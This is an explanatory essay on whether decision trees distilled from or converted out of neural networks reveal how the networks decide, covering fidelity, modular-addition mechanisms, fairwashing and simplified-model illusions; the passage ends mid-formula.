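A full tree over $M$ ReLU units has $2^M$ leaves, so two hidden units give four leaves and 96 give about $8\times10^{28}$. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called RENTT that avoids building most of the tree. RENTT runs a dataset through the network, records which patterns of active units occur, and creates only the paths for those patterns.

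*Neural networks are decision trees* (Aytekin, 2022) argued that convolutional and recurrent networks can also be converted into trees. Monke and colleagues extend the theory with derivations that include bias terms and other activation functions made of straight pieces. Smooth functions such as tanh have to be approximated by straight pieces, and each extra piece adds branches.

The resulting trees vary enormously in size:

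| Task | Hidden units | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| The function $\lvert x\rvert$ | 12 | 39 |
| A linear function of three features | 12 | 48 |
| Wine quality | 12 | 68 |
| Iris species | 12 | 114 |
| California house prices | 12 | 159 |
| Car evaluation | 12 | 398 |
| Forest cover type | 96 | 7,638,684 |

The first two rows show that an exact tree can be much more complicated than the function it computes. One test is enough for $\lvert x\rvert$, and a linear function needs none. The other nodes record the states of the hidden units, whether or not a change of state noticeably changes the output.

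The forest network has 54 input features, layers of 64 and 32 hidden units, and seven classes, which gives it about 5,800 weights and biases. Its tree has more than 1,300 nodes for each weight or bias, and about 13 for each sample in the dataset.

RENTT is much faster than EC-DT. Monke and colleagues timed both on networks of increasing size and extrapolated to 10,000 hidden units. At that size, RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and use 31 to 630 GB of memory, while EC-DT would take more than $10^{57}$ seconds. But the timings come from three datasets with 150 to 1,728 samples. Each sample can add at most one path, so a small dataset keeps the tree small however many units the network has. The forest data, with 581,012 samples, produced millions of nodes from 96 units.

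This saving also means that RENTT's tree is guaranteed to match the network exactly only on the data used to build it and on other inputs whose patterns occurred in that data. An input with a new pattern reaches a point where the tree has no branch for it. Adding the missing path requires access to the network. Monke and colleagues suggest removing only impossible patterns, which would make the tree match the network on every input but require far more computing resources.

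They did not test RENTT on images. Their code handles only fully connected networks, and they warn that image tasks may still be too large. Under their formulas, each unit adds a level to the tree, so a convolutional layer that applies eight 3-by-3 filters to an MNIST image adds 5,408 levels. If the next layer keeps the largest value in every 2-by-2 block, finding those values adds 8,112 comparisons. A single path would then contain more than 13,000 tests after two layers of a very small network.

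### Whether an exact tree is a "ground truth" explanation

Monke and colleagues describe their trees as a source of "ground truth" explanations and write that tree and network share the same inner logic. There is a good case for this. Until the tree is shortened, every test on a hidden unit is a real threshold in the network, and each path shows exactly which units are active. If two networks gave the same answers through different units, an exact conversion, unlike TREPAN, could produce two different trees. The order of tests between layers also matches the network, because the units in the second layer depend on the results of the first.

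The units within a layer don't depend on each other, so whoever converts the network into a tree has to choose their order. For two layers of five units there are $120\times120=14{,}400$ possible orders, even if every branch uses the same one. They all produce exact trees from the same thresholds, and nothing in the network favours any of them. The trees all give the same set of active units for each input, and that set is a fact about the network. But the order of decisions within a layer is chosen by the person doing the conversion, so the process claim, taken literally, fails for these trees.

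The tree also makes it hard to see that the network reuses the same units across inputs. In a network with two layers of five units, a second-layer unit applies the same weights to the five first-layer outputs on every input. In the tree, that unit can appear as up to 32 different weighted sums, one for each on/off pattern of the first-layer units. If a unit in the forest network responded to steep ground, it would appear at a huge number of nodes in the tree, and a reader would have trouble recognising them as one unit.

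*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) presents the same fact as an advantage of networks. It designs a type of network whose $M$ units represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves, which is possible because the branches share parameters. Writing out the tree in full would preserve every output but lose the sharing that makes the network compact.

Since the full trees are too complex to understand, Monke and colleagues summarise them by feature importance. For each input, they take the linear formula at its leaf and report each feature's weight, or the weight multiplied by the feature's value. On $\lvert x\rvert$ this correctly gives weights of −1 and 1, and on the linear function it recovers the weight of 4 for the main feature. On the real datasets the results differ greatly from those of LIME and other popular methods, by about 150% to 10,000% on average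 for explanations of single predictions.

These differences don't show that the other methods are wrong, because they come partly from different baselines and, as Monke and colleagues acknowledge, "importance" can mean several things. The small network above shows why the meaning matters. For $x_1=0.9$ and $x_2=0.6$, both units are active, the output is $2x_2-1=0.2$, and the answer is "yes". The weight of $x_1$ in this formula is zero, so by this measure $x_1$ has no importance. Yet if $x_1$ falls to 0.3, the answer changes to "no". Inside the network, $x_1$ contributes to both units, and its two effects cancel in the subtraction. The zero weight is correct for very small changes to the input, but it doesn't show how the network uses $x_1$.

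## Why the same outputs can come from different processes

The four exact trees for the two-unit network use different tests but give the same answer on every input. All four have a fidelity of 100%, so fidelity gives no reason to choose one over another. For the same reason, a network's agreement with a tree does not by itself show how the network decides.

### From outputs to process

The argument has three premises:

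1. Fidelity depends only on inputs and outputs. Computing it takes a list of the network's answers and a list of the tree's, and no information about how either model produced them.
2. Two different processes can give the same output on every input.
3. A method that uses only a network's outputs gets the same information from two networks whose outputs are the same. Apart from chance variation in the fitting, it therefore builds the same tree for both, even if they work differently.

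Suppose only one of these two networks makes the tree's decisions in the tree's order. The tree has 100% fidelity to both networks, but the process claim is true only of that one. So even perfect fidelity does not establish the process claim.

"Outputs" here means whatever the distillation method uses from the network. TREPAN uses only the network's top answer. Frosst and Hinton's soft trees learn from all the class probabilities, so two networks provide them with the same information only if those probabilities match.

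The argument can also be put in terms of probability. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that the network follows the tree, $H_2$ the hypothesis that it uses some other process with the same outputs, and $D$ the outputs observed. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which equals 1 because both hypotheses predict exactly the same outputs. The test therefore leaves the odds between them unchanged.

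Fidelity is still some evidence that the network uses the tree's process. Suppose someone gives a probability of 10% to the tree's process, 30% to another process with the same outputs, and 60% to processes whose outputs would differ from the tree's on at least one input. If tests show that the tree and network agree on every input, the last group is eliminated, and the other two probabilities rise to 25% and 75%. The tree's process is now more probable than before, but the other process is still three times as probable.

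### One loan rule, two trees

The second premise is easy to illustrate. A bank approves a loan if the applicant's income is high and their debt is low. One tree tests income first, and another tests debt first:

| Income | Debt | Answer | Path if income comes first | Path if debt comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Approve | income high, debt low | debt low, income high |
| High | High | Refuse | income high, debt high | debt high |
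| Low | Low | Refuse | income low | debt low, income low |
| Low | High | Refuse | income low | debt high |

The last applicant gets a different explanation from each tree. The first path mentions only income, and the second mentions only debt.

A network can apply the same rule without testing either condition first. Let one input be 1 for high income and 0 for low income, and the other be 1 for low debt and 0 for high debt. A single unit that adds the inputs and approves the loan if the sum is above 1.5 gives the correct answer in all four cases. Both trees have 100% fidelity to this network, but the process claim is false for both.

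McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) use a rule of the same form in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* to introduce "predictive equivalence", where different trees make identical predictions. They point out that the choice between such trees is arbitrary but affects the conclusions people draw.

One example is Gini importance, a common measure of how much each feature matters to a tree. The Gini impurity of a group is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of approvals, and each feature gets credit for the impurity that its tests remove. If half the applicants have high incomes and half, independently, have low debts, the bank approves a quarter of them, and the impurity is 0.375. Testing income first reduces the average impurity to 0.25, so income gets a credit of 0.125. Testing debt then removes the remaining 0.25, so debt looks twice as important as income. If the tree tests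 debt first, income looks twice as important as debt.

The effect grows with the number of conditions. In a tree that checks ten such conditions in turn, each test gets twice the credit of the one above it, so the last gets 512 times the credit of the first. McTavish and colleagues fitted three equivalent trees to data generated by a ten-condition rule, changing only the random seed, and the importance of the same variable varied widely among them. Permutation importance does not have this problem, because it depends only on a model's predictions.

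The order of tests in a fitted tree can also reflect the data instead of the network. If income and debt are independent, an algorithm that chooses each split by Gini impurity will first test the condition that more applicants fail. Fitting a tree to the same network could therefore produce one that tests income first at one bank and debt first at another.

Different trees often make the same predictions on real data too. McTavish and colleagues listed every tree up to three levels deep whose score, which combines errors with a penalty for size, was within 0.02 of the best. They counted how many distinct sets of predictions these trees made. The figures are averages over five splits of each dataset.

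| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Without pointless last splits | Different in their predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest after prison) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (accepting a coupon) | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast tumours) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

A tree's last split doesn't affect its predictions if both branches lead to the same answer. Even excluding trees with such splits, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 trees for every distinct set of predictions.

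They solve this by converting each tree into a simplified logical formula that lists the alternative sets of conditions that lead to "yes". They prove that two trees make the same predictions if and only if this procedure gives them the same formula. For the loan rule, the formula is "income high and debt low", which doesn't specify which condition to test first. If a surrogate tree matches a network on every input, the formula correctly describes when the network approves a loan, but the order of the tests on a path comes from the algorithm that built the tree.

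### Two ways to add numbers on a circle

The argument from small rules leaves open whether training produces networks that give the same answers in different ways. Researchers have studied this question closely for modular addition, in which the sum of two numbers starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number $p$. On a clock face, for example, $p=12$, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

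In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task with $p=113$. A transformer is a network with attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input. The researchers used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, the network also answered nearly all the others correctly.

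Nanda and colleagues then studied its weights and activations, and concluded that it adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ in four steps:

1. It places each number on a circle. With $w=2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$, the number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$.
2. It adds the two angles, using the identities
$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb$$
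3. It gives every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum.
4. It repeats this for several values of $k$ and adds up the scores.

The last step is necessary because, on a single circle, the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.998, hardly less than the right one. Different values of $k$ give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores leaves the right answer with a clearly higher total. The main network used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

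The evidence for this algorithm came from inside the network. The weights that turn the last hidden activations into logits consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five values of $k$. The sines and cosines of $w(a+b)$ explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations that fed into these patterns. The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead.

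In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the Clock. They trained similar networks with $p=59$, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy, but the networks with constant attention seemed to use a different algorithm, which the paper calls the Pizza.

The Pizza also starts by placing both numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them:

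$$\tfrac12\big(\cos wa+\cos wb,\ \sin wa+\sin wb\big)=\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying that line. On a clock face, 6 and 7 add up to 1, and so do 10 and 3. Their midpoints lie on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line.

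How far the midpoint is from the centre depends on the difference between the two numbers. This affects the scores, because the Pizza gives answer $c$ the score

$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The table shows the score of the correct answer for three sums on a clock face, using a single circle.

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock's score | Pizza's score |
|---|---|---|---|
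| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza fails on 1 + 7 because these numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. With $p=59$, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The trained network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be nearly opposite on another.

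The two algorithms also need different operations. The Clock multiplies values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which two ReLU units can produce as the sum $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$.

Zhong and colleagues had three main ways of telling the networks apart:

- **Changing each input slightly.** In the Pizza, only the average of the two points matters, so moving either point has the same effect on a score. In the Clock, the effects generally differ. The similarity between the two effects was 99.4% in a typical Pizza network and 33.4% in a typical Clock network.
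- **Comparing the scores of correct answers.** They measured how much these scores vary among pairs with the same difference, relative to their variation among all pairs. A low ratio means that the scores depend strongly on the difference, as the Pizza predicts. The ratio was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.
- **Removing circles.** With only one circle left, the accuracy of the Pizza network dropped to zero for pairs with certain differences, while the accuracy of the Clock network did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4% accuracy and the Clock network 100%.

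Many of the networks used neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left it to later work to analyze these networks.

A decision tree can match both the Clock network and the Pizza network with 100% fidelity on every possible input. It tests which number $a$ is, then which number $b$ is, and has a leaf for each of the 3,481 pairs. No smaller tree is exact if each test looks at only one of the two numbers, because changing one number while keeping the other fixed always changes the sum. The tree's path for 10 + 3 is "$a$ is 10, $b$ is 3", which includes none of the circles, angles or midpoints that the networks use instead of looking up pairs.

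The Clock and Pizza networks give the same top answers, but their logits differ, so a method that learns from probabilities could in principle distinguish them. Soft outputs are therefore more informative than top answers, but they still don't determine the process. In a ReLU network, replacing a hidden unit with two copies, each with its outgoing weights halved, leaves every logit unchanged. Processes with the same outputs can also differ more than this, as when two trees for the loan rule have opposite orders but identical probabilities at matching leaves.

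### Whether these networks really work differently

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later disputed that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms in trained networks (*On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025). They examined one network of each kind from those published by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the hidden units by frequency, and looked at how the activations in a group varied over all pairs of inputs. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions, and the pairs formed a disc, as expected if the network had added the two points. The researchers concluded that both kinds of network use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice.

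The paper's measurements suggest that the two kinds of network are similar but not identical. In networks with ordinary attention, some hidden units contain the combined term the Clock requires, as well as the simpler terms. The test based on small changes to each input still separated the two kinds strongly on average, but it could not classify every network.

The study also included a simpler network, without attention, that receives the two points side by side instead of added together. In this network, the variation was spread evenly over four dimensions and formed a torus, a ring doughnut shape. The network represents $a$ and $b$ separately in its first hidden layer, whereas a network that has only the sum of the two points can't tell 3 + 10 from 10 + 3. So even if the Clock and the Pizza turn out to be the same, networks trained on this task can contain different information at the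 same stage.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider this difference minor because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. They suggest that all the networks map two points on a circle to the point for their sum, though they use different intermediate steps.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), from largely the same team, makes a broader claim of this kind. McCracken and colleagues compare what the networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each hidden unit responds to a set of roughly similar answers, and combining units with different frequencies narrows the possibilities to one. McCracken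 and colleagues regard the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of this abstract algorithm, much as two programs can search a graph in the same way but store the data differently.

Whether two processes are the same therefore depends on how abstractly we describe them. A description such as "check income and debt, and approve if both are acceptable" fits the income-first tree, the debt-first tree and the network with one unit, because it leaves out the order. This doesn't support the process claim, which is about particular decisions in a particular order.

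Comparing answers could not settle the disagreement, because both kinds of network answer correctly. Both sides relied instead on logits, the effects of small changes, and hidden activations. The networks are tiny and their task is completely understood, but research on them continues. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) re-examines how a trained two-layer network uses points on a circle to add precisely.

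### Block's machine

Cognitive scientists have long drawn the same distinction for computer models of the mind. In psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn's terms, two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. A tree that matches a network's output on every input is weakly equivalent to it, but the claim that the tree shows how the network decides requires something closer to strong equivalence.

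In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. According to this view, two systems could behave exactly alike in all actual and possible circumstances and still differ in their processing.

His example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. The number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, so its makers could in theory list all those in which one participant sounds sensible. After each remark from its human partner, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the conversation so far and gives the next line. It would sound intelligent for an hour without working anything out.

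Philosophers disagree about whether this shows that intelligence depends on internal processes. The argument about trees relies only on the weaker point that a lookup table can behave exactly like a system that works differently. Nobody could build Block's table, but the tree with 3,481 leaves is a lookup table of the same kind, and a computer can easily store it.

### Coincidence, simplicity and equal reasoning

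A small tree can match thousands of a network's answers even if the network is not tree-like inside. An algorithm chose the tree because it agreed with the network, and a small tree will agree with any accurate network if the task itself has a simple solution. In the room occupancy data from Nguyen and colleagues, for example, a tree with two or three short rules matched nearly all the answers of a network with ten hidden units.

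The reply is stronger when a tree also predicts the network's mistakes, as TREPAN's tree for heart disease mostly did. The simplicity of a task doesn't explain why the tree and the network make the same mistakes, although some of those mistakes may come from cases that are hard for any model. If the tree predicts mistakes that only this network makes, it has captured something about the function the network computes. But several trees can compute that function, as in the loan example, and so can processes that aren't trees.

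Training may favour simple processes, which would make the simplest tree with the right outputs a good guess at the network's process. In Bayesian terms, this changes the prior odds but leaves the likelihood ratio at 1. Support for the process claim would then come from an assumption about training, which measuring fidelity does not test.

The assumption would also have to be about what is simple for a tree, which may not be simple for a network. The loan rule takes two tests in a tree and one weighted sum in a network. Modular addition with $p=59$ takes 3,481 leaves in a tree, while a trained network can do it with a few circles. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention in their networks, the algorithm they tended to learn changed from the Pizza to the Clock, so what is easy to learn depends on the network's design as well as the task.

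Some researchers think that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar internal mechanisms, a view called the universality hypothesis. The later work on modular addition was partly an attempt to defend it. If the hypothesis is true, matching outputs are better evidence that two networks work alike than the argument so far suggests. But the hypothesis is only about networks, so it gives no reason to expect a network to resemble a decision tree, which has a different structure and usually learns by a different procedure.

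The most direct way to block the argument is to deny the second premise by adopting the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption but don't defend it.

Two models that use the same reasoning on the same inputs will make the same predictions, but models can also make the same predictions using different reasoning, as the two loan trees do.

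Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the first half that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model it explains. This is the basis for using fidelity as a test, and the argument does not refute it. They conclude from the second half that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. By that standard, a method that correctly found a Clock in one network and a Pizza in another would be unfaithful. An exact conversion from the network's own units could also be unfaithful, because it can produce different trees for networks with the same outputs.

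### What low fidelity rules out

Fidelity is therefore much more useful for refuting the process claim than for supporting it. If a network makes all the tree's decisions for an input, in the same order, and gives the answer at the leaf, it must agree with the tree. So if the two disagree on an input, the network did not follow the tree's path for that input.

A tree can't show how the network decides on inputs where their outputs differ, and it may not show this even where their outputs match. TREPAN's tree for heart disease had a fidelity of 94.1%, meaning that it agreed with the network on that share of test patients. The tree is therefore wrong about the network's process for at least 5.9% of the patients, and could be wrong about it for all of them.

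When the tree and the network disagree on an input, the tree's path as a whole doesn't describe how the network decided, but some steps on it may still be right. The network might separate animals from vehicles as the tree does, then choose between cat and dog in some other way. Low fidelity alone doesn't show which step is wrong, or whether a slightly different tree would describe the network correctly.

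Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates a model's reasoning and loses information, so someone can nearly always find an input where it fails. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which kinds of input. Measuring fidelity separately for each leaf, as Johansson and colleagues did, partly does this, because it shows where the tree cannot be describing the network's process. If the tree and network agree on only half the inputs at a leaf, the path to that leaf describes the network's process for at most that half. If they agree on nearly all of them, the path could describe the process for nearly all the inputs there or for none.

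## Surrogates that match the outputs but misstate what the network relies on

Suppose a bank shows a regulator a surrogate tree that tests income and postcode, while its network uses income and race. If postcode is strongly correlated with race, the tree can match nearly all of the network's outputs, and the regulator may conclude that the network ignores race.

### How correlated inputs hide the difference

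In a made-up version of this case, 500 loan applicants belong to group A and 500 to group B. Most of group A lives in the north of the city, and most of group B lives in the south. The network approves applicants who have a high income and belong to group A, while the tree approves applicants who have a high income and live in the north.

| Applicants | Number | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
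| High income, group A, north | 190 | Approve | Approve |
| High income, group A, south | 10 | Approve | Refuse |
| High income, group B, north | 10 | Refuse | Approve |
| High income, group B, south | 190 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Low income | 600 | Refuse | Refuse |

The two models disagree on 20 applicants, so the tree's fidelity is 98%. Among the 400 applicants with high incomes, it is still 95%. But for the 190 high-income applicants from group B in the south, the tree's path attributes the refusal to postcode, when the network refuses them because of race. If one of them moved north, the tree would predict an approval and the network would still refuse.

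The models' outputs match only as long as postcode predicts race. In a city where both groups were split evenly between north and south, the models would disagree on half of the high-income applicants, and fidelity would fall to 80%.

This tree hides the network's use of race, but its approvals still show the effect. The network approves 40% of group A and nobody from group B, while the tree approves 38% of group A and 2% of group B. Anyone who counted the tree's approvals by race would see that something was wrong.

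In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still misstate what the model relies on. In their example, two features always have the same value. The model tests the prohibited one and the explanation tests the other, so their outputs agree on every input that occurs.

They also give a bound for less extreme cases. Let $e$ be the share of inputs on which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model. Let $r$ be the share on which the best substitute model without the prohibited features disagrees with it, and let $a$ be the fidelity lost by keeping those features out of an explanation of the substitute. Some explanation without the prohibited features then disagrees with the original model on at most

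$$e+2r+a$$

of inputs. If these are 1%, 2% and 0.5%, an explanation that never mentions race can have a fidelity of at least 94.5%. The important term is $r$, which is small when the other features make it possible to work out a person's race.

### How such explanations affect trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this on bail decisions, using records of about 32,000 defendants with 37 features each. They asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use. The students clearly favored excluding race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider prior jail time and failures to appear in court.

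The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. The model was a set of readable rules, so they could show some participants the model itself and others only an explanation of it. Each explanation was another set of rules that imitated the model's answers. Participants said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
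|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only 41 people took part in this stage, about ten per row, so the percentages are uncertain. But the difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is very large, even though the researchers warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Participants could not tell from the fidelity figures which explanations were misleading.

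Lakkaraju and Bastani left out race and gender on purpose. An ordinary tree-building algorithm could do the same by accident, because when two features are almost interchangeable, it uses whichever fits even slightly better.

### Fairwashing

A surrogate can also hide the unequal outcome, if its maker selects it for that purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use the title's term for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists. A rule list is a series of if-then tests that stops at the first one that applies, so it is equivalent to a decision tree with a leaf at every level. The program looks for the list with the lowest value of

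$$(1-\beta)(1-F)+\beta U+\lambda K$$

where $F$ is the fidelity to the unfair model, $K$ is the number of rules, and $U$ is the unfairness, here the difference between two groups' rates of favourable answers. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much unfairness and length count. After finding the best list, the program removes one of its conditions from those available and searches again. In each run it produced 50 lists, from which a dishonest company could pick the most convenient.

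Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two datasets. Adult Income contains 1994 US census records and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000. The ProPublica data covers offenders in Florida and is used to predict who will reoffend within two years. The unfair models were random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, but the researchers show in an appendix that the method also works against a neural network. From the lists with at most half the forest's unfairness, they chose the one with the highest fidelity. They also used the FairML tool to rank the features by their influence on each model.

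| Dataset | Unfairness of forest | Unfairness of rule list | Fidelity | Rank of gender or race in forest | Rank in rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% | 2nd (gender) | Last |
| ProPublica | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% | 5th (race) | 13th |

The ProPublica list disagrees with the forest on a quarter of the people, so it is not a close match. The result for Adult Income is stronger, but about three quarters of the people in that dataset earn less than the threshold. A list that answered "no" for everyone would have no unfairness by this measure and would probably agree with the forest on about 80% of people.

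Even a surrogate with high fidelity can greatly misstate how differently a model treats two groups. If the groups are equal in size, disagreeing with the model on 5% of people can change the difference in their approval rates by 10 percentage points, as long as every disagreement is a refusal in the favoured group or an approval in the other. Cutting the forest's unfairness on Adult Income from 0.13 to 0.058 would in principle take disagreement on no more than 3.6% of people. The rule list disagrees with the forest on more people than that, partly because it is short.

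LaundryML can also produce an explanation for a single person. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on 2,634 women who had received an unfavourable answer from the forest and whose neighbourhood in the data showed some unfairness. For each woman, the program found a rule list that gave the same answer as the forest and had zero unfairness among similar people.

The follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), covered four datasets, four measures of unfairness and several kinds of model, including deep networks. A logistic regression surrogate could always cut the unfairness by at least half while keeping fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on a bank's marketing data, 81% on the Florida records and 90% on credit card defaults. The credit card and marketing results are less impressive than they look. The credit card models had differences of only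 two or three percentage points between men and women to begin with. In the marketing data, only about one customer in nine accepted the bank's offer, so a surrogate that always answered "no" would agree with the models most of the time.

The surrogates worked about as well for people whose data had not been used to fit them. They also matched models they had not been fitted to. One surrogate, fitted to a deep network, agreed with it on 95% of people and with three other models on 93% to 95%. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that a drop in fidelity on new people, or after a company updates its model, is not a reliable sign of fairwashing.

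### Detecting a fairwashed surrogate

In *Washing the Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) instead compare fidelity between groups. They report that fidelity differs significantly more between groups for fairwashed surrogates than for honest ones, and that their detector still works against an adversary who knows about it. Such a detector has to consider the direction of the disagreements as well as their number. The postcode tree has 98% fidelity in both groups, but whenever it disagrees with the network, it wrongly refuses people in group A and wrongly approves people in group B.

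Such differences are only a warning sign, because some divergence between groups is inevitable whenever a surrogate is imperfect (*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, 2026).

The 2021 follow-up proposes computing the range of unfairness among all surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If the range is wide, a company has a lot of freedom to choose a surrogate that makes its model look fair. For a deep network, the range was wider on Adult Income than on the Florida records. The range measures the opportunity for fairwashing, but it can't show that anyone has done it.

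An auditor who can run the model on real applicants can detect unequal outcomes from its answers, without a surrogate. This only works if the company gives the auditor the same answers it gives its customers. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) therefore compares the answers from a company's query interface with data from a second source. Both should reflect the same model, so inconsistencies between them suggest manipulation.

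### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

A simplified model can mislead even when everyone involved is honest. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers and then simplified parts of them, as researchers often do to understand a network. Like distilled decision trees, the simplified transformers were meant to let people draw conclusions about the original network from a model that is easier to understand.

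In one task, networks had to predict the next closing bracket in strings with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten levels deep. The trained networks seemed to do this by working out the depth of each bracket and then finding the most recent unmatched one at the current depth. Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors used in the second step by keeping only the directions in which the vectors varied most. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often made different predictions.

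The simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. Relying on that alone can cause errors. After the string `( [ { } ]`, for example, the next closing bracket must match the round one, at depth 1, but a model that selects the most recent opening bracket at any odd depth will pick the curly one, at depth 3. This shortcut would always work if strings never went deeper than two levels, because 1 would be the only odd depth. The real networks are more complicated, but both the original and the simplified version often made this kind of mistake, choosing a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow.

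The bracket shortcut fails for the same reason as the postcode tree. Two different processes can agree on familiar data because the things they rely on occur together there. When one occurs without the other, the processes give different answers. Unfamiliar data therefore tests the process claim in a way that more data of the familiar kind cannot.

How well a surrogate matches the network depends on which correlations the new data breaks. Friedman and colleagues also made a version of the network that attends to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original on new patterns and differed only on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. Anyone relying on the simplified version would have overestimated the original's accuracy there.

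They found similar problems in larger networks that predict the next character of code. After training on Java, the simplified networks matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but just as well on more deeply nested Java. The differences were largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages.

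One explanation is that simplification keeps whatever varies most, which may not include everything the network relies on. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy and one hard feature. With only two components of its internal representation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until the researchers kept at least four. Surrogate trees have a similar weakness. TREPAN first expands the nodes where the tree and the network disagree most, so if the tree's size is limited, it may never add a test that matters only for rare inputs. Those inputs may be common in new data.

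### Agreement in predictions, attributions and mechanisms

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examines when researchers can study an open language model in place of a closed one. It measures separately whether two models give similar answers, whether the same parts of the input drive those answers, and whether the models work similarly inside. These distinctions also apply to trees, but the paper's figures can't be used to predict how well a distilled tree would do, because its surrogates are existing language models that nobody trained to imitate the target.

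The main test uses yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, the researchers compute the log-odds, the logarithm of the model's probability for "yes" divided by its probability for "no". To find out which sentences drive the answer, they delete one sentence at a time and record the change in the log-odds, called the attribution. In a model with accessible internals, this change can be broken down as

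$$\Delta\ell=\lVert\Delta\mathbf z\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf v\rVert\cos(\Delta\mathbf z,\mathbf v)$$

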